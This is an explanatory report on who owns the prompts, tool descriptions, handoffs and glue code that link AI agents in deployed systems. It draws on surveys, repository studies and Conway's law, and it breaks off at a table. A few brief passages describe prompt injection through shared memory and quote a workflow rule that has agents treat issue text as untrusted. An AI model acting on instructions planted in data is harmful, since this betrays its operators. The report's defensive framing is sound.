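# Who owns the prompts and glue code that connect AI agents in deployed systems

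## What connects the agents in a deployed system, and what does it mean to own it?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a task over several steps and can use tools, such as a database search or a payment service. In some products, several agents share a task, and an orchestrator, which may be another agent or an ordinary program, divides the work among them and passes results between them. The connections between agents are mostly instructions, tool descriptions, settings and small programs that move data from one place to another. People write this material, change it and sometimes forget about it. When a connection between two agents fails, it may be unclear who was responsible for maintaining it.

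A hypothetical online shop handles refunds with four agents, each from a different team. The support team's intake agent reads the customer's message and picks out the order number and the complaint. The compliance team's policy agent decides whether the shop's rules allow a refund and, if so, how much. The payments team's payment agent sends the money, and the messaging team's notification agent writes to the customer. A platform team runs the orchestrator.

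### The parts of the connecting layer

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, which is everything around the model that turns it into a working agent. The researchers read the source code of eleven harnesses, nearly all for programming work, and found seven subsystems that each harness either has or deliberately leaves out: the loop that alternates model calls with actions, the connection to the model, tools, memory, permissions, coordination with other agents, and ways to add features. The connecting layer consists of the parts inside and between harnesses that link one agent to another.

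Prompts are part of what connects the agents. Each of the shop's agents has a system prompt, which holds the standing instructions that a model receives before any user's message. An orchestration prompt covers when and how to pass work on, for example that a case goes to payment only after the policy agent has approved it.

A tool description is the text a model uses to work out what a tool or another agent does and how to call it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to tools. In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a tool's definition includes a name, a description and a schema, which is a formal list of the fields the tool accepts. The specification labels the description "human-readable", but models also read it and act on it. If a tool creates shopping baskets that expire after a day, the specification recommends saying so in the description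 so that the model can take it into account. Deleting a sentence from a description can therefore change what the system does.

A handoff transfers a task, with some of its context, from one agent to another. OpenAI's *Handoffs*, a guide to the company's toolkit for building agents, describes several parts of a transfer. The handoff appears to the model as a tool, with a default name such as "transfer_to_refund_agent". Developers can rewrite the tool's description, specify data that the model must supply, and filter the earlier conversation, which the receiving agent otherwise gets in full. OpenAI also recommends adding a prepared passage about handoffs to each agent's prompt. A company could make different people responsible for these parts.

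Agents also need an agreed message format. In the shop, this has fields for the order number, the amount, the currency and the verdict. A2A, a protocol through which one agent delegates work to another, provides a format for agents built by different teams. The Agentic AI Foundation, a body for open agent standards, says that A2A treats the agent receiving the work as opaque. The caller gets a task number, the states the task passes through and a card describing the agent, but not the agent's tools, memory, model or plan. A team on one side of the link therefore has to maintain it without seeing how the agent on the other side works.

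Routing code picks which agent receives a case next. A mistake here can be hard to notice. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that when a router misclassifies or drops an event, the system doesn't crash, even though it handles nothing. Retry code repeats a failed call, which is harmless for a search but risky for a payment. If the payment agent sends the money but its confirmation never arrives, a retry may pay the customer twice unless the system recognises the repeat.

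Permissions determine what each agent may read and do. Shared memory is a store that several agents read from and write to, such as the shop's file on each case. With shared memory, agents don't have to send each other everything in messages, but one agent's output becomes another's input. This can create an opening for prompt injection, an attack that hides an instruction in text the model should treat as data. The remaining piece is glue code, which mainly moves data between components. In the shop, a short script turns the policy agent's verdict into a request that the payment agent accepts.

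Companies write much of this themselves. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed the teams behind 20 deployed agent systems and found that 17 had built their own implementation instead of using an outside framework. In their wider survey, however, 61% of deployed systems used a framework. Even with a framework, the shop would have to write its own refund rules, descriptions and prompts.

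### Why a prompt is hard to classify

A prompt reads like documentation, works like code and is often stored with configuration settings. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024), a study of how prompts change in open-source projects, calls prompts a new type of software artifact that fits none of the established categories.

The resemblance to documentation is clearest in agent instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which developers keep with a project's code to tell agents how to work there. These files go out of date as manuals do. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites earlier findings that developers rarely delete old instructions, and credits Treude and Baltes with the term "context rot" for stale ones. But Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, examined 2,303 such files and concluded that they change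 as configuration code does, through frequent small additions. The difference matters in practice because a person who reads an outdated manual may notice a problem and ask a colleague, whereas an agent may act on an outdated instruction every time it runs.

A prompt is unusual as code because nobody can tell what it will do just by reading it. Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu (2026), in *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems*, point out that small changes of wording can alter an agent's behaviour and that identical inputs can lead to different plans. A reviewer who sees that someone has replaced "should" with "must" can therefore predict very little about the effect.

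The way developers store prompts also makes it harder to establish who owns them. According to Tafreshipour and colleagues, developers keep prompts in variables, functions or configuration settings, with blanks that the program fills in at run time. They often split a prompt into fragments and join them only when the program calls the model. The whole prompt may then exist only in a running system, and someone who approves a change to one fragment may never have seen the rest. The boundary between prompts and configuration also shifts. Barbaste and colleagues compared eight harnesses across one quarter of 2026 and saw rules about behaviour moving from prompt text into configuration.

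Companies often divide responsibility by type of material, with writers maintaining the manuals, engineers the code and administrators the settings. A prompt can fall to any of these groups, or to none. *The Prompt Triangle* (Chakraborty and Steghöfer, 2026) describes plans to test a model in which a prompt combines requirements, architectural guidance and implementation constraints. In many companies, these would come from different people. *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026) still lists how to document, version, review and retire prompts among the questions for future research.

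### Glue code and the 2015 warning

Worry about connecting code predates language-model agents and goes back to *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper by ten Google engineers. Technical debt is a metaphor for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. The engineers used "glue code" for the mass of supporting code that moves data into and out of general-purpose machine-learning packages, and suggested that a mature system might end up with at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% glue code. These figures are rough judgements from experience, and the paper reports no measurements.

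They complained that glue code ties a system to the quirks of one package and makes alternatives hard to try. Agent systems have a similar problem. Pan and colleagues heard from teams whose prompts and surrounding code had come to depend on a particular model's behaviour, so a newer model could break the workflow. One team kept old models running alongside the new ones for this reason.

The 2015 paper is mostly about engineering cost, but several of its explanations concern who is responsible for what. Sculley and colleagues suspected that separating research and engineering roles too much is a root cause of glue code. They warned of "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without its maintainers' knowledge. They also warned that when one team owns a signal and another owns the model that depends on it, even correcting an error in the signal can do damage, because the model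 has adapted to the error.

That last problem can also occur in the refund shop. Suppose the policy agent has always included the shipping fee in the refund by mistake, and the glue script subtracts the fee before payment. The compliance team notices the mistake and corrects its agent. The script still subtracts the fee, so customers now receive too little, even though both agents work as their teams intend.

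The Google engineers had seen both researchers and engineers treat configuration as an afterthought, and they recommended a full code review for every configuration change. A prompt stored as a setting is prone to the same neglect.

Recent papers extend the idea to agents, so far mainly by argument. *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) describes what 31 known kinds of AI debt, including glue code, would look like in a system of agents. Hydari and colleagues describe "prompt cascades", in which teams keep adding local instructions ("be polite", "do not promise refunds", "respond in JSON") until nobody can safely edit the prompt. They think some of these rules belong in schemas or ordinary program checks, where a test can catch a violation. Moving a rule there may also make a different team responsible for it.

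### Five things that "owning" can mean

People use "owner" for at least five roles, and the tools companies use to record ownership tend to capture one or two of them.

The author is whoever wrote the prompt or code. A project's history makes the author easy to identify, but authors change jobs. An editor is anyone with permission to change it, which for a prompt on a settings page may include people who never touch code. An approver must agree before a change takes effect. In 2017, the code-hosting company GitHub added an approval feature that uses a file called CODEOWNERS to assign reviewers to parts of a project, and *Automated Code Review Assignments* (2025) treats this as an alternative way to define ownership. A responder gets the call when something breaks. The review site Yelp (2021) links each engineering team in its ownership records to an escalation policy, which sets whom the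 paging service alerts. Finally, someone may be answerable, which means having to explain the consequences to managers, customers or a regulator, and put them right.

Each role can belong to a different person, even for one small item. Suppose the shop has a setting that caps automatic refunds at 200 euros, which both the policy agent and the payment agent read. A contractor wrote it, managers in the support team can change it, a compliance officer approves changes, the payments team's engineer is called when it fails at night, and the finance director answers for the losses.

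*Ownership at Large* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) notes that the most suitable owner of a code file, data table or configuration at Facebook changes as the company reorganises and people take on other work. It also matters what unit ownership is assigned to. GitHub's *How we organize and get things done with SERVICEOWNERS* (2023) describes a second register, which the company keeps beside CODEOWNERS because one service can span several code repositories. A handoff between two agents can also span repositories, but it may not count as a service in any register.

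In this report, an owner is a named person or team that approves changes to something, keeps it current and answers for it when it fails. Something is unowned if no person or team does all three, however many people edit it. Developer guides use the word differently. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* discusses which agent should own the reply to the user, and that kind of ownership passes between programs during a conversation without involving any person.

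### Who owns what in the refund system

The table lists the shop's connecting parts and who holds each role. The entries are invented, so they are not evidence of how common such gaps are in real companies.

| Connecting part | Author | Editors | Approver | Responder | Answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's system prompt | Agent's team | Agent's team | Agent's team | Agent's team | Agent's team |
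| Orchestration prompt | Engineer who has since left | All five teams | Any one engineer | Platform team | Nobody |
| Tool descriptions of the four agents | Each agent's team | Agent's team, platform team | Platform team | Nobody | Nobody |
| Message format | Platform team | Platform team | Platform team | Platform team | Platform team |
| Glue code from policy to payment | Contractor | Compliance and payments teams | Either team | Nobody | Nobody |
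| Routing code | Platform team | Platform team | Platform team | Platform team | Platform team |
| Retry code | Platform team | Platform team | Platform team | Payments team | Payments team |
| Permissions | Security team | Security team | Security team | Security team | Security team |
| Refund limit (shared setting) | Contractor | Support managers | Compliance officer | Payments team | Finance director |
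| Shared case file | Support team | All five teams | Nobody | Platform team | Nobody |

Four parts have a clear owner. Another four (the orchestration prompt, the tool descriptions, the glue code and the case file) have nobody answerable for them, although more than one team can edit each. The retry code and the refund limit are less obvious cases because they have a name in every column, but different people approve changes and answer for the results. For example, if the platform team raises the number of retries and some customers receive two refunds, the payments team has to explain a decision it did not make.

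The shipping error is in the glue code. The person who wrote that code has left, and two teams can edit it. No one receives an alarm, so customers would probably discover the error before the shop did.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes*, observe that an agent run in a large company involves business, development, platform, security and data teams, which change different things at different speeds. They propose a primary owner for each of four broad layers, and want decision rights to stay separate even where one team builds several layers. They have not tested this design in a working company. It would give the platform and governance teams most of what the table leaves open, though a line in a prompt about refund rules could plausibly belong to the business side.

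The number of links depends on how the agents communicate. If each of the four may call any other, there are 4 × 3 = 12 directed handoffs, counting policy to payment separately from payment to policy. If all traffic passes through the orchestrator, each agent needs one link in and one link out, for a total of 4 × 2 = 8. For *n* agents, the formulas are *n*(*n* − 1) and 2*n*. They are equal for three agents, but ten agents have 90 possible direct handoffs and only 20 links through an orchestrator.

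With direct calls, six pairs of teams have to agree on how their agents communicate. With an orchestrator, only four pairs do, and each includes the platform team. That makes responsibility easier to assign, but it also puts knowledge of refunds, payments and customer messages into a prompt run by a team that specialises in none of them. Another drawback, according to Anthropic, is that information one agent finds and another needs has to pass through the orchestrator, and critical details often get lost after several such handoffs.

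Real systems may use far fewer links than the maximum. In 16 of the 20 cases that Pan and colleagues studied, developers had defined a structured workflow in advance. The shop could likewise run its agents in a fixed order with only three direct handoffs. Even a short chain has drawbacks. Hydari and colleagues describe an insurance workflow, observed by one of them, that ran separate agents for car, home and life policies in sequence. Each handoff added a point of failure, and a change to one step could require rechecking the whole chain.

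## Who writes and maintains these prompts and interfaces today?

Evidence about who maintains the prompts and glue code in companies comes mostly from people who build agents, industry polls, and the edit histories of public software projects. None of these sources covers all five ownership roles for a single prompt, so any account of current practice has to combine partial records.

### Engineers write most prompts, largely by hand

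Pan and colleagues have some of the most detailed data on agents already in use. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses, 86 of which described systems in production or in a pilot. Respondents could skip any question, so the survey figures for these deployed systems come from 53 answers on how teams write prompts, 31 on how they check results and 29 on their biggest challenges.

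Most of the people in the study were engineers. Software and machine-learning engineers made up a large share of the 108 people who gave their role in the full survey, and the interviewees were engineers and senior technical leads. This is partly because the researchers recruited through professional networks and technical events and screened interviewees for hands-on work on the system. Such a sample would probably miss a support manager who rewrites a prompt on a settings page.

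Developers wrote fixed prompts by hand in 34% of the 53 systems, and in another 45% they drafted prompts with help from a language model. Only 9% used a prompt optimiser, a program that tries different wordings and keeps the ones that score best, and one of the 20 interviewed teams had explored that approach. People wrote most deployed prompts in 2025, though models may well write a larger share a year later.

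A prompt written by one person can still contain content from several people. Of the 33 systems with a known prompt length, about half used fewer than 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while four used more than 10,000. According to the interviews, the long prompts often grow over time as teams add guardrails, exceptions, policy constraints and specialist instructions. Pan and colleagues write that prompts in mature systems increasingly serve as "centralized coordination artifacts". Much of the added content presumably comes from people outside the engineering team, such as lawyers, support staff or compliance officers, even if an engineer types it in, but the study didn't trace where each passage came from.

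The company that writes a prompt sometimes depends on its client to know whether the prompt is right. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams served external business customers. One team tuned its agent's configuration by hand for each client, using the client's feedback. Another, which automates communications, had to work with different tools and localised dialogue in each deployment.

### Experts check answers more often than wording

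Nurses, operations engineers and other specialists appear in the study mainly as checkers. Of the 31 deployed systems with data on evaluation, 74% relied on people to judge whether outputs were correct, 52% used a second language model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules. Many combined these methods. All the interviewed teams that used a model as a judge also had people review its work. Two of them sent experts the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

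This catches bad answers but is a weak test of a prompt change. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark, a set of tasks with known correct results to rerun after every edit. They relied instead on user feedback, monitoring of the live system and A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results. The feedback can be slow. An error by an agent that handles insurance approvals may only show up later, as a financial loss or a delay for a patient.

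An expert can approve an agent's answers without reviewing the prompt that produced them. In the refund shop, a compliance officer could check a hundred refund decisions and find them all correct without opening the orchestration prompt or the script that subtracts the shipping fee. The engineer who edits the script may not know the refund rules well enough to notice a mistake in it. Pan and colleagues show that companies divide writing and checking in roughly this way, but they don't show how often errors go unnoticed as a result.

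Their evidence on ownership is thin. None of the 11 topics in the interview outline is who approves or maintains prompts. The survey asked respondents to rank five groups of challenges, one of which, transparency and governance, included "clarifying who is liable for agentic decisions". Of the 29 people with deployed systems who answered, one (3%) ranked that group first and 11 ranked technical performance first. The researchers caution that a low rank means a lower priority, not that teams have solved the problem.

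### Polls about who answers for AI

Industry polls cover responsibility more directly, though usually for AI systems or agents as a whole. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT audit, security and governance, polled more than 3,400 professionals in these and related fields. It asked who would bear final responsibility if an AI system did harm or made a serious mistake at their organisation. The largest share, 28%, named the board or executives, while 18% named the chief information or technology officer and 13% the chief information security officer. A fifth didn't know.

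"Don't know" is hard to interpret here, because an auditor may be unaware of an arrangement that the engineering department knows well. Still, a company would expect the people in this poll to know, and they were also unsure about more practical matters. When asked how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, 56% didn't know, and ISACA put the figure at 59% among European respondents. Stopping a system is the responder's job, so the uncertainty isn't only about who takes the blame afterwards. ISACA sells courses and credentials in AI audit and security, which gives it an interest in showing that companies are unprepared.

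Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports a survey specifically about agents. When an agent takes an unintended or undesired action, 28% of organisations hold security or IT responsible, 25% development or engineering, and 18% business or product owners. Another 15% were unsure. ISACA's respondents named senior executives while these named departments, perhaps only because the polls offered different answers. In both polls, no answer came close to a majority, and 15% to 20% of respondents couldn't name anyone.

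Finding the right department also requires knowing that an agent was involved. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of organisations couldn't clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's.

The Cloud Security Alliance also worked with Zenity (2026), which sells security products for AI agents, to survey 445 IT and security professionals about how many of their companies' agents have an owner. Only 15% said that more than three-quarters of their agents had defined ownership, and 34% could see an owner for just 26% to 50% of them. More than half reported unsanctioned agents, which are especially likely to lack an owner on record.

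That question covers agents but not the connections between them. Each of the refund shop's four agents belongs to a team, so the shop could truthfully report that 100% of its agents have defined ownership, even though nobody would be answerable for its orchestration prompt or glue code. Surveys that count agents probably understate how much of the connecting layer is unowned.

Large companies report a related confusion over decisions. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, describes Vanson Bourne's survey of 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. More than half said that AI their teams use can act within set rules without routine review, or complete whole processes without human approval. Thirty-seven percent said AI had confused who owns a decision. These are managers' beliefs about their own teams. Knowing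 who owns a decision also doesn't establish who owns the prompt that shaped it, or vice versa.

### One main editor per file

Public code repositories record how people changed a file, which is firmer evidence than a manager's impression, but they are a poor guide to private companies. Public projects often depend on volunteers, and most of the files researchers can study are instructions for programming agents. A bank may require its legal department to approve prompt changes, or it may keep the prompt in a supplier's web console, where no code history records the edits. It isn't obvious whether private companies maintain their prompts better or worse than public projects do.

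The earliest large record comes from Tafreshipour and colleagues, who examined 1,262 prompt changes in public projects. Developers mentioned only 21.9% of these changes in the commit message, the short note that accompanies a change. The data end in August 2024, before AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md came into use, so they describe earlier practice. But developers still seem to leave much undocumented. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites a later census of 22,854 popular repositories, in which 74% of the instructions to agents came without a reason. Someone who inherits an unexplained instruction can't easily tell whether it is safe to remove.

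In *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) studied who edits these files and what the files contain. They sampled 1,000 repositories from a larger dataset, half from its more popular projects and half from its less popular ones, and found 3,387 agent instruction files in four formats. To study maintenance, they used a smaller set of 448 files from 283 repositories, whose changes they could follow through 943 pull requests (proposed changes that others can review before they take effect).

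The researchers measured "ownership concentration", the share of a file's recorded edits made by its most active contributor. It was very high, and the median file had one author. The table gives the results by format. The figures from the ownership section cover all 3,387 files, and the last two columns cover the 448.

| Format | Files with a section on ownership or contacts | Top contributor's average share of edits | Most common occasion for an edit |
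|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | 25.6% | 96.2% | On its own, with no code change (52.5%) |
| CLAUDE.md | 17.9% | 91.0% | Together with a code change (65.2%) |
| GitHub Copilot instructions | 16.2% | 88.5% | After an agent's pull request failed or needed heavy review (48.2%) |
| Cursor rules | 15.4% | 90.8% | Together with a code change (54.2%) |

The average shares overstate how much one contributor dominates, because a file with only one recorded edit automatically scores 100%. In the maintenance set, 40.4% of files had only one edit. For Copilot instructions the figure was 47.7%, which implies that the remaining files averaged about 78% ((88.5 − 47.7) / 52.3 ≈ 0.78). The same calculation for CLAUDE.md gives about 86%, so one contributor still dominates even when single-edit files are excluded.

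Shanto and colleagues took the edit histories from a dataset of pull requests that AI coding agents had submitted, so edits that people made directly may be missing. Some of the "contributors" may also be agents' accounts, in which case a high concentration of edits among them would be weak evidence about human responsibility.

More fundamentally, an edit history identifies authors but doesn't show who had to approve a change, who keeps the file current or who answers for the damage if it is wrong. Suppose the contractor who wrote the refund shop's glue code had made every edit to it. Its ownership concentration would be 100%, the highest possible score, even though the contractor has left and nobody is answerable for the script. A file with ten editors may still have a clear owner who reviews all their changes.

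Some files do have a section on ownership or contacts, which the researchers define as covering the responsible teams and how to reach them. This was the rarest of the 16 categories they looked for. It appeared in 18.8% of files on average across the four formats, or about 21% when each format is weighted by its number of files. Only seven of the 5,396 recorded additions and deletions of headings concerned ownership, all of them additions, compared with 1,198 for instructions on building and running the software.

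An ownership section may name the people responsible for parts of the code without mentioning the instruction file itself. Its absence also proves little, because a project can record reviewers elsewhere, such as in a CODEOWNERS file. Headings may soon become an even less reliable sign of who is responsible. When Shanto and colleagues gave a small language model their template and a short summary of each project, it produced an ownership section for all 62 test files. They note that having the section doesn't mean it names the right people.

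### Paths get fixed, but broken rules stay

Shanto and colleagues warn against taking the 40.4% of files with a single recorded edit as a sign of neglect, since a file that nobody changes may still be correct. The larger census also provides evidence against neglect, as four in five sets of instructions were edited after their creation.

*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, by Ghimire and Damian, compared 3,602 instruction files with the code they describe. Ghimire and Damian checked 41,090 statements about where files and folders are and estimated that only 2.2% were real errors, compared with 3.5% in the README files that projects write for human readers. When moving code made a statement out of date, developers fixed it 61% of the time, mostly in the same commit that moved the code.

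Another study they cite found outdated references to code in 23.0% of 356 repositories. The two results can both be true, even though this one sounds worse, because a single outdated reference is enough to put a whole repository in that group.

Rules about how the code should be organised did much worse. Ghimire and Damian tested 184 rules on which parts of a program may use which others. Thirty-three of them (18%) were already broken, usually by older code, on the day they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken.

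Ownership may explain part of the difference, although the study didn't test this. Anyone who moves a folder can correct its path in the instruction file. A broken rule is harder to resolve because somebody has to decide whether to change the code or the rule. If there is no owner, contributors may not have the authority to change either. The team may also be leaving the rule alone deliberately because it describes a goal they are still working towards.

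If so, a prompt without an owner could stay accurate on simple facts but become wrong on policy. The refund shop's prompt, for example, could have an up-to-date list of the four agents' names but a wrong instruction about shipping fees that no team feels entitled to change.

Ghimire and Damian cite a study by Cai and colleagues that included a survey of 99 practitioners. Developers said they changed their rules mainly to correct the AI's errors, usually by adding a prohibition. In 160 cases where the researchers could check the affected code, it followed the rules more often after the update. Adding a prohibition therefore seems to work, at least locally, which helps explain why people keep doing it even when they aren't responsible for the whole file.

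### When two files give different instructions

Different programming agents read different files, so a project that uses several agents may have several sets of instructions. Among repositories with any instruction file, Shanto and colleagues found more than one format in 42.2% of those in the more popular half and 21.6% of those in the less popular half.

Dawarich, an open-source program for tracking location history, has both an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md file. AGENTS.md tells agents to check JavaScript formatting with Prettier, while CLAUDE.md requires a different tool, Biome. An agent's work may therefore depend on which file it reads.

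To see how common this is, the researchers paired sections on the same subject from different files in the same repository and compared 386 of the pairs by hand. In 62 (16.1%), an agent would behave differently depending on which section it followed. They found no two instructions that an agent couldn't follow together. Fewer than half of all the pairs applied to the same part of the project, so some of the differences were probably intentional, and 16.1% is best taken as an upper estimate of accidental disagreement in this sample.

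Two other findings suggest how accidental disagreements could arise. Where AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md existed side by side, they covered nearly the same topics but used different headings. The median overlap was 0.929 for topics and 0.273 for headings, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Someone who updates "Running tests" in one file may not notice "Test commands" in the other. The files also change on different occasions, as the table shows. Developers mostly edit CLAUDE.md along with the code, but they often edit Copilot instructions after an agent has had trouble. Shanto and colleagues say their analysis doesn't establish whether separate editors cause the disagreements.

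The refund shop has a similar problem. Its refund rules could appear in the policy agent's system prompt, the agent's tool description and the orchestration prompt. If a different person maintains each version, the agents could end up with different rules even when all three people are careful.

### Instructions from another project

Programming agents usually use their instruction files when a developer starts a task. GitHub Agentic Workflows are closer to the agents in deployed products because they run on a schedule or in response to an event. Each workflow is written as a text file. Settings at the top control when the agent runs, what it may access and which tools it has, and the body contains its instructions in ordinary language. A compiler then turns the file into an automated job.

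In *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows*, Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues (2026) found 365 projects that use such workflows and have at least 10 GitHub stars, which are similar to bookmarks. In 108 of them (29.6%), at least one workflow used instructions kept in another repository. The people who write those instructions may not be responsible for the project that runs them, or even know about it. This resembles the "undeclared consumers" in the 2015 paper on machine-learning debt, except that text now passes between the projects.

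A change to the original instructions takes effect in a borrowing project only after that project compiles them again, which gives its developers a chance to review the new version. Khelifi and colleagues recommend treating borrowed instructions like any other outside software, by recording the exact version in use and checking whether an update changes the agent's permissions, costs or authority. Checking the file's length isn't enough, because a third of the edits that changed its content left the number of lines the same. Someone in the borrowing project has to do this work, but the repository data don't show how many projects have assigned it to anyone.

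The longer-lived of these files get regular attention. The researchers followed 348 files whose first and last changes were at least 120 days apart, and 78.2% of them still received updates in the fourth month. This group excludes files that people created and then abandoned, so the figure can't be applied to workflows in general.

Changes to settings and changes to instructions tend to happen separately. Out of 8,575 changes, 44.8% affected only the settings, 37.8% only the instructions and 17.3% both. In a company where a security team controls permissions and a product team writes the instructions, more than four-fifths of such edits would involve only one team. This division is convenient unless the same rule appears in both places. In one Microsoft project, the instructions limit an agent to one comment, and the settings enforce the same limit. If somebody raised the limit only in the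 settings, the agent would still have instructions to stop at one.

Khelifi and colleagues also read a sample of workflow bodies and classified the instructions in 288 of them. More than nine in ten described tasks, outputs, constraints and the steps to follow. Only 25.0% contained any safety instructions, such as limits on running outside code or revealing private data, and 9.4% (27 files) addressed prompt injection. One of these, from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, includes a rule that the agent must treat text in issues and comments as untrusted and never carry out arbitrary instructions it finds there.

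The other workflows may still be protected despite the low figures, because the researchers classified only the body of each file, and the settings may already restrict what an agent can read or change. A limit in the settings is usually better protection than a sentence asking the agent to be careful. The figures do show that most people who write these instructions leave prompt injection to some other part of the system, which is reasonable if someone else has taken care of it.

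### An agent that edits other agents' instructions

Microsoft and outside contributors develop the .NET runtime, which runs programs written for the company's .NET platform, in a public repository called dotnet/runtime. Khelifi and colleagues describe three agent workflows in the repository that handle failures in the project's automated tests.

Every 12 hours, the first agent investigates failed tests and files an issue for what it finds. The second reads those issues and tries to repair the code. If it succeeds, it opens a draft pull request. Otherwise, it asks the people responsible for that part of the code for help. The third runs daily and reviews the other two agents' work and comments from the human maintainers. It then proposes changes to the other agents' instructions and to the shared guidance on writing issues.

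Each workflow runs on its own schedule, and the agents exchange information through issues, pull requests and records of earlier runs, with no orchestrator passing work between them. The wording and layout of an issue are therefore part of the connecting layer, although an inventory of direct handoffs would miss this link. If the first agent began to describe failures differently, the second might misread them even though nobody had changed its instructions.

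One incident shows how the instructions change. The repair agent tried to modify a platform-specific cryptography test, but the change was rejected in review. The third agent then proposed a rule sending such cases to the specialists for that area. Its automated attempt to submit the rule failed, so the proposal remained as an issue. On 29 July 2026, after human review, maintainers merged a pull request that added the rule.

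In terms of the five ownership roles, an agent wrote the first version of the rule and a person approved it. The approval role matters more than usual here because the third agent can suggest new instructions every day, and a change to the shared guidance can affect both other agents. A reviewer has to judge how a new sentence will influence later runs, which is hard to do by reading it.

Microsoft's .NET team has written that it has "full ownership for everything we ship", referring to its use of GitHub's Copilot coding agent. The agent had opened 878 pull requests in dotnet/runtime over ten months, and the team had merged 535 of them. The team as a whole clearly accepts responsibility, but neither its statement nor Khelifi and colleagues identify who maintains these three agents' instructions from day to day.

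They present the case as an illustration and make no claim about how many projects work this way. The case is encouraging because the agent's mistake led to a better rule, which people checked before it took effect. But the automated submission had failed, and the repair agent would have kept running on its old instructions if someone hadn't then picked up the issue.

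## Why do the connections between teams end up without an owner?

Companies tend to assign people to named things, such as an agent, a service or a database. A connection between two teams' agents starts as an agreement between the teams, and each may see it as outside its job. A 1968 article on how committees design things explains where such connections come from and suggests why they end up without owners.

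### Conway's argument

Melvin Conway, a computer programmer, published "How Do Committees Invent?" in the magazine *Datamation*. Softpanorama's *Conway law* reprints the text. He used "system" to mean anything with connected parts, such as a transport network, a government or a theory of why a plane crashed.

He argues that dividing a large job among groups settles some of the design before any detailed design work begins, because whoever divides the job needs a rough idea of its parts. The division also rules out any design that would require two groups to talk when they have no way of doing so.

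Conway then considers the finished system, in which each part was designed by some group. If two parts exchange anything, their designers must have negotiated an interface, which is an agreed form for the exchange. A link between two parts is therefore evidence of a link between the groups that designed them. If the parts exchange nothing, Conway says, their designers had nothing to negotiate, so the groups have no link either.

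He called this relationship a homomorphism, a mathematical term for a mapping that preserves structure. Both the system and the organisation can be drawn as dots joined by lines, with one dot for each part of the system and one for each group in the organisation. Wherever a line joins two parts, a line also joins the groups that designed them, unless one group designed both. If every part has its own group, the two drawings are identical. If a group designed several parts, those parts merge into a single dot in the organisation's drawing.

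The claim about parts that exchange nothing is weaker. Suppose the refund shop's compliance team also builds a fraud agent that exchanges data with the payment agent. The compliance and payments teams then have to talk, even if the policy agent and the payment agent have no link. A homomorphism requires only the claim about parts that do exchange something.

On Conway's account, all four teams in the shop's orchestrator design must have talked to the platform team, but compliance and payments may never have talked to each other. Their agents still depend on each other, because the script between them assumes the policy agent has included the shipping fee and subtracts it. The contractor who wrote the script must have learned about the fee somehow, perhaps by asking both teams. If so, the two teams were connected only through the contractor, and they lost that connection when the contractor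 left.

Conway compared the parts of a system to subcommittees and the interfaces to coordinators. The rest of this explanation is an inference, since he wasn't writing about ownership. A subcommittee may keep its members and budget after the design is finished. Coordination may amount to a few meetings, or to one person who does it alongside other work, and it can stop as soon as the two parts work together. Nobody is then responsible for the interface, though each part still has a team.

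### A law with several versions

Conway recalls that *Harvard Business Review* rejected the paper because he hadn't proved his thesis. He put the word "proof" in quotation marks in the paper, and he concedes in a footnote that the central claim may be trivial, depending on what counts as meaningful negotiation. If reading another team's manual counts, almost any working link is evidence of communication, so the law would almost always hold.

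His examples don't settle the matter. A research organisation assigned five people to write a compiler (a program that translates other programs into a form a computer can run) for the language COBOL, and three to write one for ALGOL. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three. But the organisation had assigned staff based on estimates of difficulty and time, so the COBOL compiler might have needed more phases whoever wrote it.

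Later writers changed or strengthened the claim. Wikipedia's *Conway's law* quotes a 1979 textbook that calls the structures of an organisation and its design "isomorphic", meaning they match exactly. It also describes a disagreement over whether organisations shape designs, designs shape organisations, or both. To explain missing owners, we only need the weaker claim that people find it easier to create and maintain a connection when they already talk to whoever is on the other side.

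### The same product from two kinds of organisation

MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, compared pairs of products that do the same job but come from very different organisations. One in each pair came from an open-source project with many contributors in different places, most of whom never met. The other came from a smaller team that worked closely together, usually inside one company. The two products should have similar structures if a product's purpose determines its design. If the organisation also affects the design, the scattered contributors should produce a more modular product, in which developers can change one part without affecting many others.

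The researchers traced the chains of calls between source files and calculated a "propagation cost", the average share of files that a change to one file could affect, counting the file itself. The same calculation works for the refund shop. If its four agents run in a fixed order and each relies on all the agents before it, a change to the intake agent can affect all four, a change to the policy agent can affect three, and so on. The propagation cost is then (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) / (4 × 4) = 62.5%.

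| Type of product | Open-source project | Propagation cost | Close-knit team | Propagation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash | 7.7% | MyBooks | 47.1% |
| Word processor | AbiWord | 8.3% | StarWriter | 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric | 23.6% | StarCalc | 54.3% |
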